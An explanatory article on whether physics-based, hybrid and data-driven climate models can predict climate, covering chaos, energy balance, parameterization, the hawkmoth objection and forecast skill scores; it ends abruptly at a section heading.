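# Can data-driven climate models predict a complex climate?

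## What climate models predict and how they are built

A climate model is a computer program that simulates the atmosphere, and usually the oceans, land and ice, to predict the average weather over decades, how much it varies from year to year, and its extremes. *ClimateBench v2.0* (Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a set of standard tests for climate models, defines them purely by their output. Any program counts if it takes a scenario of outside influences on the climate, such as rising carbon dioxide, and produces the resulting climate statistics over several decades. Until recently, almost all climate models solved equations from physics. Some newer ones learn from records of past weather, and others combine the two methods. All of them leave out most of the detail of the real atmosphere, and it is not obvious that any of them can predict how the climate will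 change.

### Forecasts, predictions and projections

Weather is the state of the atmosphere at a given place and time. Climate is the statistics of weather, traditionally over 30 years, according to the glossary of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. A weather forecast starts from measurements of today's atmosphere and computes how the atmosphere will change. Its details become inaccurate after about a week because small errors in the starting measurements grow. A climate projection starts from an assumed path of greenhouse gas emissions and computes the resulting weather statistics, not the weather on a particular date.

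The IPCC's *Near-term Climate Change*, a chapter of its fifth assessment, uses summer in Melbourne to explain how climate can be predictable when daily weather is not. At the end of spring, anyone can predict from the yearly cycle of sunlight that summer will be warmer on average, although nobody can forecast the weather on its individual days. Greenhouse gases similarly make projections possible because they raise surface temperatures over decades. The comparison is a little generous to climate projections, because people have observed many Melbourne summers but have no thermometer readings from a world with twice the pre-industrial carbon dioxide.

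Seasonal and decadal predictions fall between weather forecasts and long-term climate projections. They start from the observed state of the climate, as weather forecasts do, but they predict averages over a season, a year or several years. Slow changes in the ocean make this possible. *New report suggests more global temperature records ahead*, published in May 2026 by the World Meteorological Organization, the UN's weather agency, combined predictions from 13 institutes. It put global temperatures in each year from 2026 to 2030 at 1.3°C to 1.9°C above the 1850–1900 average, with an 86% chance that one of those years would be warmer than 2024, the warmest year on record. Part of the reasoning was a seasonal forecast of an El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, at the end of 2026, which would raise the odds of a record in 2027.

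Knowing the starting state helps a prediction less as time passes. According to the IPCC chapter, averaged over the globe, the starting state and outside influences contribute equally to the predictability of surface air temperature after about three years in one Canadian model. For upper-ocean temperature in an American model, the two contributed equally after about two years in the tropics and seven to eleven years outside them. Well past that point, a prediction and a projection from the same model become indistinguishable.

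### Forcing, variability and the "if" in a projection

Climate scientists call an outside change to the planet's energy balance a forcing, and they measure it in watts per square metre. Added carbon dioxide is a forcing. So are changes in the sun's output and the reflective particles that volcanoes and burning fuels put into the air. The part of climate change that forcing causes is the forced response. The rest is internal variability, the fluctuations that the climate produces by itself, El Niño among them. The IPCC writes the temperature at time t as a sum:

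T(t) = Tf(t) + Ti(t)

Here Tf is the forced part and Ti the internal part. This is bookkeeping, and the two parts can still affect each other.

The observed record contains only the sum of Tf and Ti. To separate them, modellers run an ensemble of many simulations with the same model and the same forcing but slightly different starting states. El Niños occur in different years in each simulation, so they cancel in the average over a large ensemble. That average is an estimate of Tf, and the spread between the members shows roughly how large Ti is. A single simulation therefore shouldn't be expected to match the observed temperatures year by year, even if the model is excellent. Other ensembles use different models, and their spread also reflects disagreement about how the climate works. Neither kind of ensemble can reveal an error that all its members share. The IPCC glossary notes that modellers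 need comparisons with observations to find such errors.

Future forcing depends on what people burn, build and plant, which the equations of fluid motion can't supply, so modellers take it from a scenario. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) describe the newest set of seven scenarios in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) stress in *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science* that none is a forecast. The highest scenario assumes that governments roll back current climate policies, and a middle one keeps policies as they stood in 2025. The lowest ones cut emissions fast enough to end the century near 1.5°C of warming or to bring temperatures back down after a peak. Van Vuuren and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the scenarios because that requires subjective judgments that few of their colleagues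 share. The scenarios also assume that climate change does no damage to the societies producing the emissions, and the projections in *Future Global Climate*, a chapter of the IPCC's sixth assessment, mostly assume no major volcanic eruption this century.

A projection has the form "if emissions follow this path, the climate will respond this way". In an older scenario, SSP5-8.5, the path leads to a forcing of about 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100, hence the last number in its name. Van Vuuren and colleagues now judge its emissions implausible, because renewable energy has become cheaper, climate policies have emerged and recent emissions have grown more slowly than the scenario requires. Their judgement concerns economies and governments, and leaves open whether the models that ran SSP5-8.5 computed the right response to it. Even for a given scenario, the amount of warming is uncertain.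 The new highest path has lower emissions than SSP5-8.5, but the World Climate Research Programme says in its *cmip7 scenarios explainer* that warming above 4°C by 2100 is still possible, because the climate's response is uncertain.

Climate sensitivity is the usual summary of that response. Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the warming after carbon dioxide has doubled and the climate has had time to settle. The transient response is the warming when carbon dioxide reaches double its starting level in an idealised run, after 70 years of 1% annual growth. It is smaller because the ocean is still taking up heat. Watson-Parris and colleagues point out that observed warming constrains the transient response much better than equilibrium sensitivity. They cite recent work in which changes to a model shifted its equilibrium sensitivity substantially but barely changed its transient response. A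 model's good match to the past century is therefore weak evidence that it predicts the eventual warming correctly.

### One time step of a physics-based model

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into boxes, or grid cells, stacked in dozens of layers. Each cell holds one temperature, one pressure, one humidity and one wind. Nobody has a general exact solution to the equations of fluid motion, so the program advances all the cells together in short steps. In outline, if X stands for all the values on the grid, a step of length Δt is

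X(t + Δt) = X(t) + Δt × [D(X) + P(X)]

D is the part the program computes from the equations of motion, in which pressure differences drive the winds and the winds carry heat and moisture from cell to cell. P is everything else, including processes too small for the grid to resolve.

*Leveraging higher-order time integration methods for improved computational efficiency* (Dong, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes the order of calculations in E3SMv3, a global model from the US Department of Energy. The standard version of E3SMv3 has cells about 110 km wide and a time step of 30 minutes. In each step, the model first calculates the motion of the air. A separate routine then estimates the effect of deep convection, the tall columns of rising air in thunderstorms. The model runs the remaining cloud physics in six five-minute steps, each of which covers turbulence and shallow clouds, then droplet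 formation, then rain and ice. Finally, it calculates radiation, which is how much sunlight and infrared heat each layer absorbs, emits and lets through. Carbon dioxide directly affects this radiation calculation. Each routine starts from the values the previous one produced. The atmosphere also exchanges heat and water with the ocean, land and ice components every 30 minutes. A simulated century takes about 1.75 million of these 30-minute steps.

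Most of P consists of parameterizations. A parameterization is a rule that computes the average effect of sub-grid processes, meaning those smaller than a cell, from the cell's own values. Clouds are the main reason for having them. A thunderstorm is a few kilometres across, so more than a thousand could stand side by side in one 110 km cell. Even cells 1 km wide, which can hold a thunderstorm, miss the small cumulus clouds that come before it, according to the ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes' *What is a climate model?*

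Modellers can use smaller cells to capture finer detail. E3SM, for example, has versions at 27 km and 3.25 km. But smaller cells also need shorter time steps. *The ARP-GEM1 Global Atmosphere Model. Part I* (2024), on a French model, lists steps of 900 seconds at 55 km, 600 at 12 km and 300 at 6 km. *How do climate models work?* (Carbon Brief, 2018) gives a rule of thumb that halving the width of the cells takes about ten times the computing power. Going from 110 km to 3.25 km means halving the width about five times, so by that rule it takes roughly 100,000 times the computing power, and the cells are still too large to capture small cumulus clouds.

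Climate models also use coarse time steps. Dong and colleagues ran E3SM's rain equations outside the full model, on columns of air from its simulations, and compared a single 300-second step with a solution built from very short ones. The amount of rain water in the air differed by 78%. The error hardly shrank until they cut the step more than a hundredfold. The full model stays stable at 300 seconds because hard limits keep quantities such as raindrop size within a sensible range.

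### Physics-based, data-driven and hybrid models

E3SMv3 is a physics-based model. A hybrid model keeps the equations of motion but replaces one or more of the approximations in P with a learned component. NeuralGCM, from Google, is the standard example. It computes the large-scale flow of the atmosphere from physics and uses a neural network to estimate the effect of everything below the grid scale.

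A data-driven model has little or no physics built in and learns the whole step from X(t) to X(t + Δt). One example is ACE2-ERA5, from the Allen Institute for AI, which *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (2026) describes as fully data-driven. Its developers trained it to minimise the squared error of its output over the globe. Users supply sea surface temperatures, sea ice, incoming sunlight and the average carbon dioxide concentration, and the network computes the state of the atmosphere. ACE2-ERA5 is also an emulator, a fast learned model that reproduces a slower model or a reconstructed record.

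The record in this case is ERA5, the European reanalysis on which most data-driven models train. A reanalysis is a gridded reconstruction of past weather. It combines observations with a forecast model, which fills in the places and quantities that nobody measured. The forecast model behind ERA5 is physics-based, so even a data-driven network that trains on ERA5 learns some physics indirectly, along with any errors in it.

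Physical models also depend on data. Watson-Parris and colleagues remark that these models contain many relationships that modellers have fitted to limited observations, and that as the models grow more complex, they risk fitting the present climate too closely. The fitting can also hide mistakes. When a time step is too long and the rain comes out wrong, modellers may adjust a constant in a parameterization until the result looks right. Dong and colleagues warn that modellers may have to readjust the constant whenever the step changes, because it was compensating for an error caused by the time step. "Data-driven" is therefore a matter of degree, since data determine some constants in E3SMv3, the whole of P in NeuralGCM, and nearly everything in ACE2-ERA5.

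### How modellers compare their models

Modelling centres build their models differently and get different answers. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) exists to help them find out why. *An evolving CMIP7 and Fast Track in support of future climate assessment* (Dunne, 2025) describes it as an international research activity within the World Climate Research Programme that designs coordinated experiments. Centres run these experiments with the same inputs and publish the output, which the IPCC's reports draw on heavily. Simulations of the past ended in 2014 in the sixth round, CMIP6, and extend to 2021 in CMIP7. Dingley and colleagues expect more than 30 centres to take part in CMIP7. Results had begun to arrive by November 2026, when EERIE, a European ocean-modelling project, held a seminar, *All things CMIP7* (2026), on data that centres had submitted or were about to submit.

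"Coupled" means that the atmosphere and the ocean in these models affect each other. In a simpler prescribed-ocean run, modellers simulate only the atmosphere and supply sea surface temperatures and sea ice from the historical record. The first coordinated comparison of physics-based climate models, in 1989, used this design, and CMIP still includes such runs. Machine-learning models are now at the same stage. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026) reports on the AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP), which Koldunov and Lessig proposed in late 2024 and which uses prescribed-ocean runs covering 1979 to 2024. The design allows a clean comparison, but it is a lenient test because much of the warming over those years is already in the sea temperatures the models are given.

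### Three doubts

There are three reasons to doubt that climate models can predict the climate. One is chaos, which means that tiny differences in the starting state lead to large differences later. A prediction for 2050 can therefore seem absurd when the forecast for the week after next is unreliable. According to the IPCC glossary, changes in the statistics of a chaotic system "may still be predictable", but the extent to which they are is in doubt.

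Missing detail would be a concern even if the atmosphere were not chaotic. Clouds help determine how much the planet warms, but most are smaller than a grid cell, and a small error in their average effect could add up over 1.75 million steps.

Another problem is that climate projections concern conditions that no one has observed with modern instruments. Watson-Parris and colleagues put this problem at the centre of their tests. The equations of motion will hold in a warmer world, but constants that modellers fitted to today's climate might not, and a data-driven model relies almost entirely on what it learned from the past. Gavin Schmidt gives an example in *AI and climate modeling update* (2026). Weather emulators learn from ERA5 that conditions usually stay much as they were a moment ago. If a researcher suddenly raises the ocean temperature, a physics-based model warms the air above it,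 but an emulator tends to leave the air much as it was.

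## Why a model that leaves out detail can still predict

### Small errors and the limit of weather forecasts

In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963), the meteorologist Edward Lorenz studied three equations that very roughly describe a layer of fluid with a warm bottom and a cool top. The equations contain nothing random and their solutions stay within fixed bounds, yet the solution he computed never settled down or repeated itself. Lorenz showed that solutions of this kind are unstable, so two states that differ imperceptibly can eventually evolve into considerably different ones. He concluded that no method can precisely forecast the distant future, because nobody can measure the present state of the atmosphere exactly.

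A simple rule from the same paper shows this effect. The rule doubles a number between 0 and 1 if it is below one half. If the number is above one half, the rule doubles it and subtracts the result from 2. The same rule is then applied to each new value. Every step doubles a small error, so two runs that start a millionth apart are unrelated after about 20 steps. But over thousands of steps, the values in almost any run spread evenly between 0 and 1. We can therefore predict that about a tenth of the values will fall between 0.3 and 0.4, even if we have no idea what the 50th value will be. Lorenz remarked that turbulent flow often has regular statistics even when its details are irregular.

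The 1963 paper didn't establish whether the limit for real weather forecasts was a few days or a few centuries. The doubling rule sets no fixed limit, since halving the starting error always extends the forecast by one more step. In 1969 Lorenz argued that this doesn't hold for the atmosphere. Tim Palmer, a climate physicist at Oxford, explains the argument in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (2024). Errors in the position and strength of a storm system double about every three days. Errors in individual clouds double faster, and errors in small turbulent eddies faster still. Because motions of different sizes affect each other, the small errors spread upward into the large weather patterns.

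Palmer illustrates the consequence with some arithmetic. Suppose that observations are perfect and that a model forecasts storm systems well for seven days. Its only flaw is that it treats the air inside each grid cell as uniform. Halving the width of the cells confines the flaw to smaller scales, but if errors at those scales double twice as fast, the improvement adds only three and a half days. The next halving adds half as much again, and so on:

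7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

On these assumptions, no computer could ever forecast more than two weeks ahead. Mathematicians haven't proved that the equations of fluid motion imply such a limit, and Palmer points out that the question is related to an unsolved problem about whether those equations always have smooth solutions.

*Climatic Predictability* (Lorenz, 1975) gives rough figures for how fast errors grow. Errors at the smallest scales reach their full size within a fraction of a day. After a day or so, they cause errors of about 1°C in temperature and 1 metre per second in wind in the larger patterns, and those errors then double every three days. Lorenz took this to indicate an absolute limit of a few weeks on predicting the weather.

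The commonly cited two-week limit on weather forecasts is less firm than its reputation. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early atmospheric model doubled every five days. Vonich and Hakim tested whether GraphCast, a data-driven weather model from Google DeepMind, could exceed this limit. They worked backwards from the weather that actually followed to find the starting state that would have given the best forecast. For dates throughout 2020, these adjusted starting states cut the average error at ten days by 86%, and some skill remained after 33 days. Forecasters can't use this method in real time because it requires knowing the outcome. The adjusted states improved forecasts from a second data-driven model, Pangu-Weather, by at most 21%, so they must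 partly have compensated for GraphCast's own faults. It is also doubtful whether learned models reproduce the growth of very small errors. Even if the true limit is a month, forecasting the weather on a particular day in 2050 is impossible.

### Two kinds of prediction

In 1975, Lorenz distinguished two kinds of climate prediction. A prediction of the first kind starts from the present state and describes what comes next, such as whether the coming winter will be colder than normal. A prediction of the second kind describes how the statistics of the weather would differ if outside conditions changed, and his example was a doubling of carbon dioxide. Like a modern projection, such a prediction is conditional and doesn't include a claim that carbon dioxide will double. It also doesn't describe the order of weather events, which the growth of errors makes unpredictable. For the doubling rule,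 a prediction of the first kind would give the next few values, and one of the second kind would describe how the spread of values would change if someone altered the rule.

Whether predictions of the second kind are possible depends on the system. They are simplest when the system has the same long-run climate whatever state it starts in, which Lorenz called transitivity. Some systems have two or more possible climates, and which one prevails may depend on chance. Others keep one climate for a very long time and then switch to another. Lorenz mentioned a conjecture that the Earth does this when it moves in and out of ice ages, but he didn't know whether it was true. If it is, a model might compute the statistics of today's climate correctly and still miss a switch to a different climate.

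Lorenz also noticed that the more predictable the climate is in the first sense, the harder it is to predict in the second. If slow fluctuations make the next decade predictable, that decade is also unrepresentative of the long run, and a modeller needs a longer simulation to find the true average. This is one reason modellers now run large ensembles. Lorenz added that people who worried about carbon dioxide would want a prediction of the first kind, about the actual climate of the next century, but might have to settle for the second.

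### The energy balance in one equation

The simplest prediction of the second kind treats the whole planet as one object with one temperature:

C dT/dt = F − λT

T is the warming in degrees, and F is the forcing in watts per square metre. λ is the extra heat that each square metre of the planet loses to space for every degree of warming. C is the heat needed to warm a square metre of the planet by one degree, most of which goes into the ocean. The left side is the rate at which heat builds up, and the right side is the forcing minus the extra loss. The planet warms until the extra loss equals the forcing, at T = F/λ.

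If F is 3.9 watts per square metre for doubled carbon dioxide, the eventual warming is 3.9/1.3 = 3.0°C when λ is 1.3 and 3.9°C when λ is 1.0.

This calculation doesn't include individual thunderstorms. Thunderstorms, snow, water vapour and everything else that changes how much energy the planet reflects or emits affect the eventual global warming only through their combined contribution to F and λ. Two models can therefore simulate different clouds and still predict the same warming, provided their totals for F and λ are the same. But a model with realistic-looking clouds will predict the wrong warming if the clouds' contribution to λ is wrong, and clouds are the main source of uncertainty in λ. Lowering λ by 23%, from 1.3 to 1.0, raises the eventual warming by 30%.

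C has no effect on the eventual warming, but it does affect the timing. If the carbon dioxide doubles suddenly, the solution is

T(t) = (F/λ) × (1 − e^(−λt/C))

Suppose the part of the planet that warms has the same heat capacity as a layer of water 100 metres deep, so C is about 13 watt-years per square metre per degree. After five years, the warming is about 1.2°C with either value of λ. After 50 years, it is 3.0°C with the higher value and 3.8°C with the lower one. The early warming is similar because its initial rate is F/C, which doesn't depend on λ. A model could therefore match the early warming very well and still be nearly a degree wrong about the later warming. This simple case illustrates the point by Watson-Parris and colleagues that past warming is a poor guide to equilibrium sensitivity. The real planet is more complicated because λ can change with the pattern of warming, and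 the deep ocean takes up heat for centuries.

### Fast weather and the slow ocean

The energy-balance equation gives a smooth curve, but measured temperatures go up and down from year to year. In 1976 Klaus Hasselmann, a German climate scientist who later shared the 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics, found a way to include these fluctuations without simulating the weather that causes them. He divided the climate into fast parts, chiefly the weather in the atmosphere, and slow parts, such as the ocean and ice. He then treated the weather as a series of random pushes on the slow parts. In the notation used above, his idea adds one term:

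C dT/dt = F − λT + ζ(t)

Here ζ (zeta) is the heat that the weather randomly adds to the ocean or removes from it. Hasselmann considered a climate with no change in forcing, so F was zero.

He compared the ocean to a large particle in water, which jiggles because much smaller molecules keep hitting it. A stormy week might cool the sea surface and a calm, sunny one might warm it, and these changes accumulate. A running total of random numbers can wander far from zero, even if each number is small. The λT term slowly pulls the temperature back. The result is "red noise", in which slow fluctuations are larger than fast ones. Over a wide range of timescales, fluctuations that take twice as long have about four times the power.

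*Perspectives on the importance of complex systems in understanding our climate* (2022) describes sea surface temperatures measured between 1949 and 1964 at Ocean Weather Ship India, a station in the Atlantic. Hasselmann's model explains their red-noise spectrum, which earlier statistical models could not do because they averaged out the weather. According to *The Physics of Climate Variability and Climate Change* (2019), many other ocean records have a similar spectrum, which supports Hasselmann's view of the ocean as a flywheel that stores heat. Matching this spectrum isn't a very demanding test, since anything that accumulates random pushes will produce red noise. But it shows that a model can reproduce slow fluctuations from the statistics of the weather, without predicting individual storms.

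The comparison with a particle in water has a limit. *A fusion of concepts* (2026) points out that the particle's friction and its random pushes are linked because both come from collisions with molecules. Hasselmann's model has no such link between the weather's pushes and the feedbacks that pull the temperature back, so the size of the ocean's fluctuations isn't enough to determine λ.

### When the small scales average out

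Parameterizations depend on a similar argument. Each one works as if the average conditions in a grid cell determined what the clouds do. Whether they do depends on how quickly the clouds adjust. If x stands for the slow, large-scale variables and y for the fast, small-scale ones, their equations have the form

dx/dt = f(x, y)  and  dy/dt = g(x, y)/δ

where δ is a small number that makes y change much faster than x. *Stochastic Climate Theory* (2016) explains that the fast variables then go through many nearly independent events before the slow ones have changed much, provided that the fast motion is chaotic enough. The slow variables respond to the average of all those events. A modeller can therefore replace f(x, y) with its average for each value of x, which is a parameterization, and represent what is left over as noise, as Hasselmann did. Chaos helps here, because it makes the small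 scales run through their whole range of behaviour quickly.

The argument fails when δ isn't small. Lorenz gave an example from the simplest models of his time, which left out even storm systems and estimated their effects from the average winds. When the winds change, small eddies near the ground adjust within a few hours, so parameterizing them from the current winds is reasonable. Storm-sized eddies may need a day or two, and by then the winds have probably changed again. The same winds can therefore occur with different amounts of transport by storms, depending on what happened earlier, so no formula that uses only the present winds can always be right. Lorenz suggested formulas that also use past winds or include random numbers.

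Today's global models compute storm systems directly, which removes that problem. But atmospheric motions come in every size, so no gap at 110 km or 3 km separates the motions a grid can represent from those it can't. Motions slightly too small for the grid last almost as long as the smallest ones it can represent. Finer grids can also make averaging less reliable. A cell 110 km wide can contain many clouds, whose effects average out fairly well, but a much smaller cell may contain only one or two.

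Palmer concludes that no fixed formula can represent processes smaller than a model's grid cells consistently, and that models should include randomness explicitly. Forecasters first added randomness to a weather model in 1999, and most weather models now include it in some form, but many climate models still use fixed formulas. Palmer thinks this contributes to their long-term errors. His claim is plausible because noise can change how a system behaves as well as blur the result. For example, when Palmer adds noise to Lorenz's 1963 equations, the solution switches less readily between its two main patterns of behaviour.

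*Theoretical tools for understanding the climate crisis from Hasselmann's program and beyond* (2023) describes how Wouters and Gottwald extended the theory to systems with only a moderate gap between fast and slow processes. *Stochastic Climate Theory* repeats DelSole's warning that, on short timescales, random terms can miss behaviour that follows definite rules. The theory explains why parameterizations can work, but it doesn't give the size of their errors in a real atmosphere, where there is no gap between fast and slow processes. Modellers have to find the size of those errors by testing.

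### The hawkmoth objection

Varying the starting state of a simulation can't correct for an error in its equations. In *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) argue that such errors are a worse problem than the butterfly effect. They claim that even a slight error in the equations of a nonlinear model compromises its ability to give probabilities that people can safely act on. They call this the hawkmoth effect, a term from Erica Thompson.

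Frigg and colleagues' main example is an imaginary fish pond. Let x be the number of fish as a fraction of the most the pond can hold. A forecaster believes that next week's value will be 4x(1 − x). The true rule is 90% of that formula plus 10% of (16/5)x(1 − 2x² + x³). For any value of x, the two rules differ by at most 0.005 after one week. Frigg and colleagues ran each rule from the same 1,024 nearly identical starting values. The results overlapped well after two and four weeks, but after eight they were almost completely separate, so the forecaster was assigning high probabilities to outcomes that didn't happen and low probabilities to those that did. In 2,048 repetitions with other starting values, the two sets of results agreed at week eight in only about a quarter of cases.

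Small errors in probability were also costly. The forecaster ran simulated casinos with odds based on the four-week forecasts, which had looked good. Most of the casinos lost their £1 million within a few rounds, and the last one failed after 40, even though the gamblers had no information that the casinos lacked.

Frigg and colleagues use the mathematics of structural stability to argue that the problem goes beyond fish ponds. Roughly, a system is structurally stable if a small change in its equations changes its behaviour only a little. Mathematicians have shown that many systems lack this property. Frigg and colleagues therefore put the burden of proof on anyone who uses a nonlinear model for prediction to show that it is structurally stable. This is nearly impossible to show for a climate model. They also concede that they have only a plausibility argument, not a rigorous proof, that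 structural instability leads to bad probabilities.

Winsberg and Goodwin (2016), in *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments*, reply that the argument rests on an analogy between simple examples and real models. They distinguish two readings of how broadly the argument is meant to apply, which have very different consequences for climate science, and consider most of its claims overstated.

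Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017) point out in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* that structural stability is an extremely strict condition, because one badly behaved model among all the similar ones violates it. A system can fail the condition even if almost every slightly wrong model of it gives almost the right answer. The solar system fails it, yet astronomers still predict the planets' positions very well. The theorems don't even cover the forecaster's fish formula, because they require each value to have only one possible predecessor, and in the formula x = 0.3 and x = 0.7 both lead to 0.84.

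Nabergall and colleagues also deny that the two fish formulas are similar in any useful sense. They prove that modellers can add any bounded function to a formula of this type and keep the one-step difference as small as they like by multiplying the function by a small enough number. Some of the resulting models will go badly wrong, while others will stay close to the original forever, so one bad example doesn't show that bad cases are common. Modellers' experience suggests that they aren't, since most small changes to a climate model leave its simulated climate much the same. But this is an impression from practice, mostly from simulations of climates like the present one.

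The mathematical reply is convincing, but the fish example has another weakness as an argument about climate. Errors in the forecaster's formula roughly double each week, as in Lorenz's doubling rule. An error of 0.005 doubled eight times is 1.28, which is more than the full range of 0 to 1. The forecast is a prediction of the first kind, and it fails by week eight for the same reason that weather forecasts fail. When Frigg and colleagues continued the simulations to weeks 16 and 32, the two sets of results began to look alike again, as both approached their long-run statistics. Frigg and colleagues reply that similar equations need not have similar long-run statistics, and that a changing climate has no fixed statistics to approach. Both points are correct, but they don't establish how much the statistics change when the equations are slightly wrong. In the energy-balance equation, a modest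 error in λ causes a modest error in the warming.

### Global and local predictions

A small difference between models can matter a great deal, and Nabergall and colleagues give several examples. A simulation that left out the chemical reactions on polar clouds could not have produced the ozone hole from any starting state. Global warming causes the Atlantic's overturning circulation to collapse in some climate models but not in others that treat ocean mixing similarly. Seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy reached New York in 2012, the European forecast ensemble predicted that it would come ashore there, while the American one predicted that it would go out to sea. The paper concludes that scientists have to look for such cases one by one, because no theorem can identify in advance which models are safe.

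The two sides are closer on climate projections than their language suggests. Frigg and colleagues say the problem's severity depends on how detailed a prediction is. They criticized UKCP09, a set of British projections that included the temperature of the hottest day in central London in 2080 and daily weather on a 5 km grid. They say this criticism is no reason to doubt that people are warming the planet or that the warming is dangerous, since basic physics and observations both support those conclusions. Nabergall and colleagues accept that even the best models are unsuitable for some projections policymakers might want. They regard regional projections as particularly difficult, but for familiar reasons, such as poorly understood processes and the coarse representation of mountains in global models.

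Global average temperature is easier to predict because heat that the wind carries from one region to another cancels out in the global energy balance. The average therefore depends on the energy entering and leaving at the top of the atmosphere and on how much heat the ocean takes up. A moderate error in a model's cloud parameterization shifts λ and produces a moderate error in the predicted warming, unless it is large enough to tip some part of the climate into a different state. The more likely danger is that all models have a similar error in λ, which would make their agreement misleading.

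Leaving out detail matters more when predicting the climate of a single region than the global average, because wind and ocean currents can bring in heat and moisture from elsewhere. A model could have the right λ and still put a storm track a few hundred kilometres too far north, which would barely affect the global average but could turn a wet region into a dry one. The model may therefore be adequate for predicting global warming but useless for predicting a region's rainfall. To predict London's hottest day in 2080, it would need to get global warming right, as well as the winds, clouds and soil moisture over south-east England.

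## How predictive skill is measured

In forecasting, skill means doing better than a simple method that needs no model. A forecast that tomorrow will be dry in the Sahara is almost certain to be right, but it shows no skill, because anyone who knows the region's average weather could make it. Forecasters therefore compare a model's error with the error of a simple method, which they call the baseline:

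S = 1 − (error of the model / error of the baseline)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1. A forecast that matches the baseline has a skill of 0, and a worse one has negative skill.

Two common baselines are persistence, which assumes that conditions will stay as they are now, and climatology, the long-term average for the time of year. Persistence is hard to beat an hour ahead, but a week ahead climatology is usually a better guess. On a warming planet, almost any model that warms will beat climatology. Extending the recent trend gives a tougher baseline.

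### Errors and correlations

The most familiar measure of error is the root-mean-square error (RMSE). For N forecasts f and the matching observations o, it is

RMSE = √[ Σ(f − o)² / N ]

Suppose the temperatures on three days were 2°C above average, 1°C below and 2°C above. The forecasts were 1°C above average, exactly average and 2°C above. The errors are −1, +1 and 0, so the RMSE is 0.82°C. Forecasting the average every day would have given an RMSE of 1.73°C, so the skill relative to climatology is 1 − 0.82/1.73 = 0.53. If the day before these three was 1°C above average, forecasting the same temperature as the day before would have given an RMSE of 2.52°C. The skill of the same three forecasts relative to persistence is therefore 0.68, so a skill score is hard to interpret without knowing the baseline.

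Forecasters also want to know whether a model puts the warm and cold spells in the right places. They first subtract the long-term average for each place and time of year, which leaves the anomalies f′ and o′. Without this step, any model in which summer is warmer than winter would look good. The anomaly correlation is then

ACC = Σ f′o′ / √( Σ f′² × Σ o′² )

The anomaly correlation is 1 when the two patterns match perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated. In the three-day example, it is 6/√(5 × 9) = 0.89. If the forecaster doubled every predicted anomaly, the correlation would still be 0.89, but the RMSE would rise to 1.29°C. Because the correlation measures only the pattern of the anomalies, not their size, forecasters usually report it with the RMSE.

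### Why squared error rewards blurring

Suppose a forecaster knows that 10 mm of rain will fall in one of two neighbouring grid cells, with an equal chance of each. If she picks the right cell, her summed squared error is 0. If she picks the wrong one, her forecast is 10 mm too high in one cell and 10 mm too low in the other, so the error is 10² + 10² = 200. Her average error from picking a cell is therefore 100. If she instead forecasts 5 mm in each cell, her error is always 5² + 5² = 50, which is half as large, even though she knows that rain will not fall in both cells.

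The average of all possible outcomes has the lowest expected squared error, so a neural network trained to minimize squared error learns to predict something close to that average. This blurs the forecast only slightly a few hours ahead, when few outcomes are possible. Further ahead, storms could be in many places, and the network predicts weak, broad patterns instead. Its RMSE may be excellent even though its heaviest rain is far too light.

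Averaging an ensemble smooths the weather in the same way. Modellers want this when they estimate the forced response, because they are trying to remove El Niños and storms, but it would be a serious mistake when estimating flood risk.

### Scoring a whole ensemble

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) avoids this problem by measuring the error of the whole ensemble. For M members x and an observation y, the standard form is

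CRPS = (1/M) Σ|xₘ − y| − (1/2M²) Σ|xₘ − xₙ|

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) of an ensemble forecast is the average distance between its members and the observation, minus half the average distance between one member and another. Subtracting the second term accounts for the ensemble's spread. Lower scores are better, and for a single forecast the CRPS is the size of the error.

If three members predict 1, 2 and 4°C and the observed value is 3°C, their distances from the observation are 2, 1 and 1, which average 4/3. The differences between members are 1, 3 and 2, which add up to 12 when each pair counts in both orders. Dividing by 2 × 3² = 18 gives 2/3, so the CRPS is 4/3 − 2/3 = 2/3, or about 0.67°C.

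The standard form penalizes small ensembles because its second term includes the distance from each member to itself. That distance is always zero, and with only three members the zeros make the spread look too small. Watson-Parris and colleagues use a "fair" form that leaves out these zeros and divides by 2M(M − 1), which is 12 here. This raises the second term to 1.00 and lowers the score to 0.33°C. If all three members had predicted the ensemble average of 2.33°C, the score would be 0.67°C in either form.

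In the rain example, a large ensemble in which half the members put the rain in one cell and half in the other has a CRPS of 2.5 mm per cell. An ensemble whose members all forecast 5 mm in both cells scores 5 mm per cell, and one whose members all put the rain in the same cell also scores 5 mm per cell on average. The ensemble that represents the real uncertainty gets the best (lowest) score. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper". The property holds only on average, and a worse model can score better by luck on any one occasion, so a fair comparison needs many observations.

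### Reliability and spread

An ensemble is reliable if its probabilities match how often events happen. When 70% of its members predict rain, it should rain about 70% of the time. In a reliable ensemble, the real weather behaves like one more member, so the error of the average forecast should typically be about as large as the members' spread around that average. If the errors are consistently larger than the spread, the ensemble is overconfident.

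A forecast can be reliable without being skillful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecast of a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly reliable but no better than climatology.

Treating the observation as an extra ensemble member also shows how little a small ensemble can reveal. With three simulations and one observation, each of the four values is equally likely to be the highest or the lowest if the model is perfect, so the observation will still fall outside the range of the simulations half the time. With ten simulations this happens 18% of the time, and with 39 it happens 5% of the time. Watson-Parris and colleagues require at least three members for most of their scored simulations and prefer ten.

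Watson-Parris and colleagues use the median score of the individual CMIP6 models as their main baseline. Pooling all the models would make a poor baseline because they disagree, which makes their combined range so wide that almost any new model centred on the observations would beat it.

### Judging a projection before its date

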